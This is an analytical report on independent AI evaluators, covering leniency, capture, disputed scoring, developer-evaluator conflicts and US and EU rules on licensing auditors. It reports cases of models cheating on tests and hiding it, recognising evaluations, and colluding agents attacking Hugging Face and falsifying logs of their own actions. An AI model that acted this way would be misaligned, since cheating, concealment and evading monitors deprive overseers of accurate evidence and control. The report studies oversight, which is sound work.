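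Scarce expertise gives evaluators a longer-lasting advantage. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack into computers. Few organisations can do more than one or two of these tests well, so a developer that fell out with its biology evaluator might struggle to replace it. But unless the law requires outside evaluation, a developer can skip the tests or have its own staff run them. A mandate would remove those options, but it would also attract new evaluators who might accept terms that METR would refuse.

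Accenture's arrival could create the first real overlap between evaluators. Its work for Anthropic includes assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends, which is close to what METR's team does there. If both publish findings about the same model, outsiders will be able to compare them, and so will Anthropic when it decides whom to invite back.

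## How much room evaluation methods leave for a softer finding

If METR and Accenture publish different findings about the same Anthropic model, it will be hard to tell whether one of them was lenient, because two honest evaluators could also disagree. In 2026, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation each published results that changed enormously depending on one reasonable choice about how to run or score a test.

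### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. Length is how long a person takes to finish the task, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a person ten hours. The horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

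METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
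|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

There is a case for each rule. Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair because the model hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the theft as a success credits the model with reaching its goal by any available means, which matters if the worry is what it could do when nobody enforces the rules. Leaving out the disputed attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

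Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while its highest is nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI would prefer the low estimate if it wanted to show that Sol was not capable enough to be dangerous, and the high one if it wanted to sell Sol to programmers. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, so it did not need to invent one to suit OpenAI, but in this case the standard rule also gave the most reassuring estimate.

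METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator depends more on the developer's evidence when its own test fails. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that drew on non-public information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

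The estimates can be very uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

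### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning published by ARC Prize, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The model is connected to the test by a harness, which is software that controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

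The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and Astra keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed the model to do. The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than its reasoning effort setting did. Across six effort settings, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, where Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off.

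Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Bigio and Sanders reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, which they said was closer to how customers use the model. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers. Both are good reasons, and ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

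The scores were not always reported with their labels. OpenAI featured the 99.9% score prominently when it launched Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says news coverage, including TNW's own, then compared that score with 7.8% for Sol, which had used the Standard harness. A developer can therefore do something like evaluation shopping even with a single honest tester, by advertising whichever of two published results suits it better.

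OpenAI wanted a high score here because ARC-AGI-3 measures a desirable ability. If a game tested the skills needed for a cyberattack, a developer would want a low score, and the Standard harness would be the lenient choice. If the danger threshold were 80%, Astra would pass under the Standard harness and fail under the other, and the evaluator could reasonably defend either choice.

### Little time, and models that recognise tests

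ARC Prize could run Astra six times with each harness, but an evaluator with only a few days before a model's release has to choose what to run. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra's biological abilities, and that SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortage of time and reduced the scope of its assessment, but a lenient evaluator could make the same cuts.

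METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through the kind of connection software developers use. It ran five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary.

More time doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models that believe nobody is watching. METR also saw Sol reason about its test environment. A model that behaves well only under observation can earn a favourable finding even from a strict evaluator. Evaluators also have to judge how realistic to make the test and how much to trust good behaviour in it.

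METR's reading of Sol's misconduct shows how much judgement evaluation involves. Sol cheated and concealed what it had done, but METR took some reassurance from OpenAI having noticed and reported such behaviour. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably catch more serious misconduct too. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sensible, but it allows bad behaviour to support a reassuring conclusion, and an evaluator looking for a soft interpretation could usually find one.

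### Thresholds in words

An evaluator or developer must also decide whether the results cross a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but below CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 partly because it still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Someone had to decide which weaknesses disqualify a model and how severe they must be.

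When models pass nearly every available test, the decision depends even less on measurement. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached this point and that the company was judging by "vibes".

A numerical threshold only slightly reduces the room for a softer finding. In the September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR, which did some of that testing, said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

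METR was also partway through a much deeper investigation, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one, just short of doubling, or between 1.4 and 2.4 times across the confidence interval.

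METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A reader who had only the September finding would have thought the threshold more distant than it looked with deeper access. None of this shows that the September finding was lenient, because METR's later estimate included newer models that the public had not seen, and Infobae notes that these raised the figure from 1.7 in another Anthropic system card.

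### How far results predict behaviour in use

Evaluators doubt how much their tests reveal about ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects the problem to grow as evaluators move from single models to groups of models working together, because each addition brings new sources of variation. Mallen thought, however, that the evidence fairly strongly supported one important conclusion, that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Evaluators therefore have much more discretion on some questions than on others.

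According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents succeeded in October at an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate for Sol implied a 50% chance of success at tasks of about 11 hours. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and models differ and OpenAI produced its own estimates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate performance because test designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

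Naam may be right about average performance, but a safety evaluator may care more about what a model can do at its best. In the OpenAI data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, so a low average could hide an ability that matters. Because performance in tests differs from performance in use, an evaluator could plausibly discount a worrying score on the grounds that real work is messier, or a reassuring one on the grounds that a determined user would get more out of the model.

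### Does immaturity make evaluators more lenient?

One reason to expect more leniency is that it is hard to detect. Suppose Orr reports a horizon of 11 hours for a model and a back-checker reports 71, with the same intervals as METR's figures for Sol. The intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, so the back-check doesn't contradict Orr's result. Honest disagreement also increases what a developer can gain by shopping around for an evaluator, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. Murrie's forensic experts were more biased on the instrument that demanded more judgement, so evaluators might also favour their clients without meaning to.

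Wide discretion could also make leniency harder to buy, because a developer can reward a lenient evaluator only if it can predict which one will be lenient. METR's rule on cheating produced the mildest of its three estimates for Sol, but it would make no difference for a model that never cheated. If results depend mostly on surprises such as whether a model cheats, a developer that chose an evaluator for its last finding might not get as lenient a finding the next time.

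This argument is much weaker for choices that an evaluator makes every time, such as how many attempts it allows, because the developer sees those before signing a contract. The ARC-AGI-3 episode shows how well a developer can also learn how a harness affects scores. OpenAI examined ARC Prize's software, identified two settings that lowered Sol's scores and measured the difference they made. It wanted higher scores, but the same knowledge would help a developer that wanted low scores on a dangerous ability. Developers probably can't predict every result, but they may not need to in order to choose a lenient evaluator.

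Weak methods could also make findings harsher, because an honest evaluator might write "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" far more often than a developer would like. This doesn't always happen. METR had no robust measurement for Sol and still judged that the model was below the critical level. The effect on competition depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator treated "cannot rule out" as a failure, developers would prefer an evaluator willing to write "no evidence of danger" about the same data. Hale would then lose clients by being cautious, unless the rules required Orr to report the uncertainty too.

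A young evaluator can also build a reputation by finding failures. METR's report on Sol's cheating brought it wide coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both. METR published its findings about Anthropic in March, and in August Anthropic still gave it access to internal data for the deeper investigation. This is evidence that strictness need not lose an evaluator its access. But developers could fix most of these flaws, and METR depends on donations, which a reputation for finding problems helps to attract. An evaluator that depended on fees would need its clients to value that reputation too.

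Immature methods seem more likely to increase leniency than to reduce it, mainly because they leave evaluators room to choose the scope of a test, the effort they put in and the wording of their findings. The link to capture is clearer than the link to competition in leniency, because an evaluator can give in to a client unnoticed whether or not it has rivals. The danger from competition could grow for a while as methods improve, because developers would learn which evaluators were predictably easier while outsiders still lacked a settled standard for calling them lenient.

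### Observations that would help decide

The most useful test would give several evaluators the same model, access and number of days, and keep each from seeing the others' results until all had finished. Running it once would show how widely findings differ, and repeating it would show whether the differences persist. If the evaluators Hale and Orr both tested the same six models and were equally likely to be milder each time, Orr would be milder on all six only 1.6% of the time. That result would therefore suggest a lasting tendency that developers could learn about. If the milder evaluator varied from model to model, developers would find it much harder to pick a lenient one.

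A lasting difference would not prove that Orr was too lenient, since Hale might be too harsh. To find out which, the evaluators would have to record their predictions and compare them with what each model did after release. Even an honest evaluator will miss some abilities, so it would be stronger evidence of leniency if evaluators the developer chose missed more than evaluators it didn't choose, given equal access and time.

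If evaluators' findings differed little when someone else fixed the number of attempts, the harness and the threshold, but differed a lot when each evaluator negotiated its own contract, the contracts would be the main source of leniency. If the findings still differed widely under identical terms, the methods would have to improve before anyone could reliably judge which evaluators were lenient.

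No such blind comparison of a frontier model appears to be public, and existing evaluations are a poor substitute. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered Chinese models, so we can't tell from them whether METR would have reached a harsher finding about an OpenAI or Anthropic model without an invitation from the company.

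## Recorded conflicts between AI developers and their evaluators

No one has yet run a blind comparison, so the closest evidence comes from publicly known cases in which an evaluator criticised a developer or came under pressure from one. There are few such cases, and most involve METR.

### Early tests that were not audits

In 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later publicly corrected people who assumed these tests were audits, describing them as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release either model. The companies supported some of METR's research with free computing credits.

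METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper test. OpenAI acknowledged in its document on GPT-4 that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). They also had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

Both METR and OpenAI disclosed these limits, so this wasn't leniency, and no rival was offering a more lenient evaluation. The nondisclosure agreements are more troubling, because METR could not have warned anyone if it had found something alarming and OpenAI had ignored it.

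### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of a maths test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original and very difficult maths problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the test, but its contract with Epoch stopped Epoch from saying so until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the test.

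In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch kept back. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems and solutions.

The secrecy was a serious conflict of interest, but OpenAI had measured the 25% score itself, so it was not a lenient finding by Epoch. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and may have used more computing power. Still, an evaluator that had given in to its funder would probably not have published the lower score. The case shows that a developer's funding can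 create the conditions for capture without capture following.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR took no payment for the reviews.

The first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR a draft in August, and METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about the model.

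One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

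METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it published three significant objections:

- Opus 4 might act on bad goals without ever writing about them.
- Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models.

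An earlier draft of the review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the published version had three and nine. METR says that Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems in the meantime, though such a drop could also mean that an evaluator had softened its review. Anthropic checked the review under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and changed nothing. METR's own checks were limited. It wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees said in private, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

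The second report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised it while METR was working, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. An automated summary on the news site PulseAugur lists the model's ability to recognise tests among the main disagreements. If the summary is accurate, one of METR's objections from October still applied to this report.

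METR was most critical of the third report. Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

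METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer. The survey's title and wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic contacted five employees who had first given a higher answer and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

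METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That public use came after Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in May does not mean that Anthropic had enough evidence in February.

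The terms of this third review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it neither did so nor made any redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so METR wrote an updated review that dropped this objection. METR (2026) also published the original review and recommended that people read that version.

None of this looks like leniency. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, as an evaluator afraid of losing access might, but it gave reasons that others can check and reported the miscounted survey answer, which such an evaluator would probably have left out. No other evaluator was competing for these reviews, so they are not evidence about the effects of competition.

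### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that one of them had set up inside a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

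OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own handling of the attack and its plans to prevent another. It could also redact any non-public information.

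The investigators were at first given two days at OpenAI's offices. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more data and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had around 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

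The findings were bad for OpenAI. Besides the scale of the attack, the investigators reported that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the records examined. But OpenAI influenced how the report presented these findings. It allowed no more than 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had contained over 100. The investigators also adjusted the report's emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

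METR's need for good relationships with developers also influenced this work, as it had the four-company pilot. The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

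This evidence of mild capture is unusually good because it comes from the evaluators themselves. It does not show that any conclusion was too favourable, since nobody outside can compare the report with the one the evaluators would have written for a developer whose goodwill they didn't need. Nor did the pressure come from competition, since the investigators worried that developers would invite nobody next time, not that they would invite someone more lenient.

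### Faulty test settings

The misconfigured tests in 2026 involving Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, were a different kind of failure. A hacking test should confine the model to practice systems, and a wrong setting can let it escape. This is dangerous, but it does not make the evaluator's finding more favourable to the developer. It may even reveal behaviour the developer would rather not have to report.

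Irregular served several developers, so one careless habit could affect tests at more than one company. Competition might encourage such habits if evaluators cut security spending to offer lower prices or faster results. A wrong setting alone is not evidence of that, because people also make mistakes in markets without competition. Knowing whether any developer stopped using Irregular afterwards, and why, would be more informative. Economic models of reputation assume that an exposed certifier loses its clients, but clients may forgive an error that did not make their own models look worse.

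### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

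Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied having shared any of the company's intellectual property. The three researchers' public letter, described in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that her job had once required her to do this, and that she had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

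OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not say publicly what the three had done. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations were not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

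The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to spell out how employees may work with them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said it agreed with these requests whether or not it did. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The agreements did set some rules for talking to evaluators, but these were restrictive. For example, OpenAI listed the employees whom Apollo may speak to freely.

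METR was not lenient and did not lose work to a competitor, whichever side is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator, and the next evaluator may learn less and so write a milder report without yielding to pressure. If OpenAI is right, it enforced ordinary confidentiality rules. The facts that would settle the dispute are not public.

The dismissals could make employees more cautious under either account, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure what is safe to say. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones, according to CNBC (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI could have reduced that fear by explaining more precisely what was allowed.

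### Has a developer ever replaced a strict evaluator?

As of late November 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer dropping an evaluator over an adverse finding, or choosing one because it expected an easier result. People in the field worry about it, though two who spoke to CNBC described a danger rather than something they had seen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of evaluators, said evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping".

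In the cases where the outcome is known, the developer kept working with its critic. Anthropic let METR review two more reports after the October 2025 objections, and five months after the May 2026 review it gave METR the widest access of any outside evaluator. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report.

Three cases are too few to rule much out. If developers dropped an evaluator after one critical report in four, there would still be a 42% chance of seeing no example in three independent cases. If they did so after half of such reports, the chance would be 12.5%. These three cases are also not independent, because all of them involve METR, which has its own money and a reputation that a developer can benefit from. A small company that depends on fees might have fared worse.

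Political pressure may also have protected METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its November agreements in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Dropping the organisation that had investigated the attack would have looked bad. OpenAI could also limit a critic less conspicuously, by agreeing to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

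METR's criticism also never threatened a product directly. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, it disputed the evidence but agreed that the risk was low. At OpenAI, it investigated something that had already happened. No public case shows how a developer treats an evaluator that tells it not to release a valuable model, which is when the developer would be most tempted to find another evaluator.

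The public record is also incomplete, which makes strict and lenient evaluators hard to compare. We know about METR's objections because METR was able to publish them. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to publish may have made equally serious criticisms in private, or none at all, and outsiders could not tell which. If a developer decided not to renew an evaluator's contract after a harsh draft, neither would have much reason to announce it. The developer would not want people to ask what the draft contained, and the evaluator would not want its other clients to think it indiscreet.

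After its work on GPT-4 and Claude in the first half of 2023, METR seems to have had no early access to new models for the rest of that year, and outsiders can't tell why. Nothing public links the gap to anything METR had found, but its nondisclosure agreements would have hidden such a link. The companies may simply have been too busy to arrange another test.

Some evaluations don't happen because nobody requests them. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. We know this only because the trust's power to request a review is public. If a developer privately considered two evaluators and chose the more lenient one, there would be no such public information to reveal the choice.

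Anthropic could veto METR's May review, but their agreement allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which would make suppressed findings easier to notice. If nothing had appeared, people would have known that an evaluation had started and could have asked why its findings were missing, though they would not have known whether the cause was a veto, a delay or a disagreement over confidential details.

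## What accreditation and licensing rules would change

In the cases so far, private agreements determined what an evaluator could see and publish, and a developer could refuse terms it disliked. Laws and bills from 2026 would replace some of that bargaining with rules. But they might not stop evaluators from competing by being lenient, because many of their supporters want evaluators to compete.

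### The case for licensed competitors

In Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and lets the private regulators it licenses decide how to achieve it. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has argued for a similar system of "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Recent US laws and bills call the private assessors independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

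Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that a test written into law this year may be useless next year. A private evaluator can change its tests without waiting for a new statute, and competition is supposed to keep it improving them. If Hale finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous ability, Orr will have to improve its own methods or lose clients to Hale.

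That works only if the government can tell whether Hale's cheaper method detects as much as the old one. Catastrophes are too rare to show this. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if its evaluator is strict and a 3% chance if its evaluator is lenient. An evaluator with two clients would then have a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe if it was strict and a 74% chance if it was lenient. The government would usually see a clean record either way, so it would have to judge evaluators by something more frequent, such as near misses or repeated tests.

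AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes compulsory insurance instead. Supporters of IVOs are aware of the problem, and Fathom's Andrew Freedman has warned about "rubber-stamping". Clark and Hadfield rely on the threat that a lenient regulator will lose its licence, but the strength of that threat would depend on the details of each law.

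### Laws and pledges so far

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets AI auditors apply to a state agency for designation as an IVO, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must write criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

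An earlier version of the law would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. Developers would have had much to gain from a favourable finding and could have chosen who issued it. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient IVO, but also less reason to hire any IVO.

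The legislature also dropped the bill's two levels of safety standard from the signed law, though they might have been worth keeping. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) had a minimum standard and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it. One supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two levels would give developers who did more than the minimum a credible way to show it. Strong insurers bought S&P's strict ratings for much the same reason.

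A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out certain audits without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must refuse work if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and the state can remove those that break the rules. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit.

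The registry may not cover the evaluators who matter most to this question. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an organisation that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might not have to register. Supervision is also expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's cost estimate for an earlier version of the bill as $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is nearly three quarters of the contributions METR received in 2024.

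Illinois went further by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which the governor signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate prepared for its final vote applies the requirement to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the audit's result.

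An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass a strict audit. Checking only compliance leaves the auditor less room to be lenient, but the public also learns less about whether a model is dangerous.

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law includes a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* says the pilot will begin on 1 July 2027. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The state could learn a lot about leniency from the pilot if it had two IVOs assess the same system without seeing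 each other's results.

In the European Union, developers that signed the safety chapter of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers choose the evaluators, but the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts for them, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on a developer's chosen evaluator. A developer that broke its pledge under the voluntary White House Accord would risk only embarrassment.

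### What the FRONTIER Act would require

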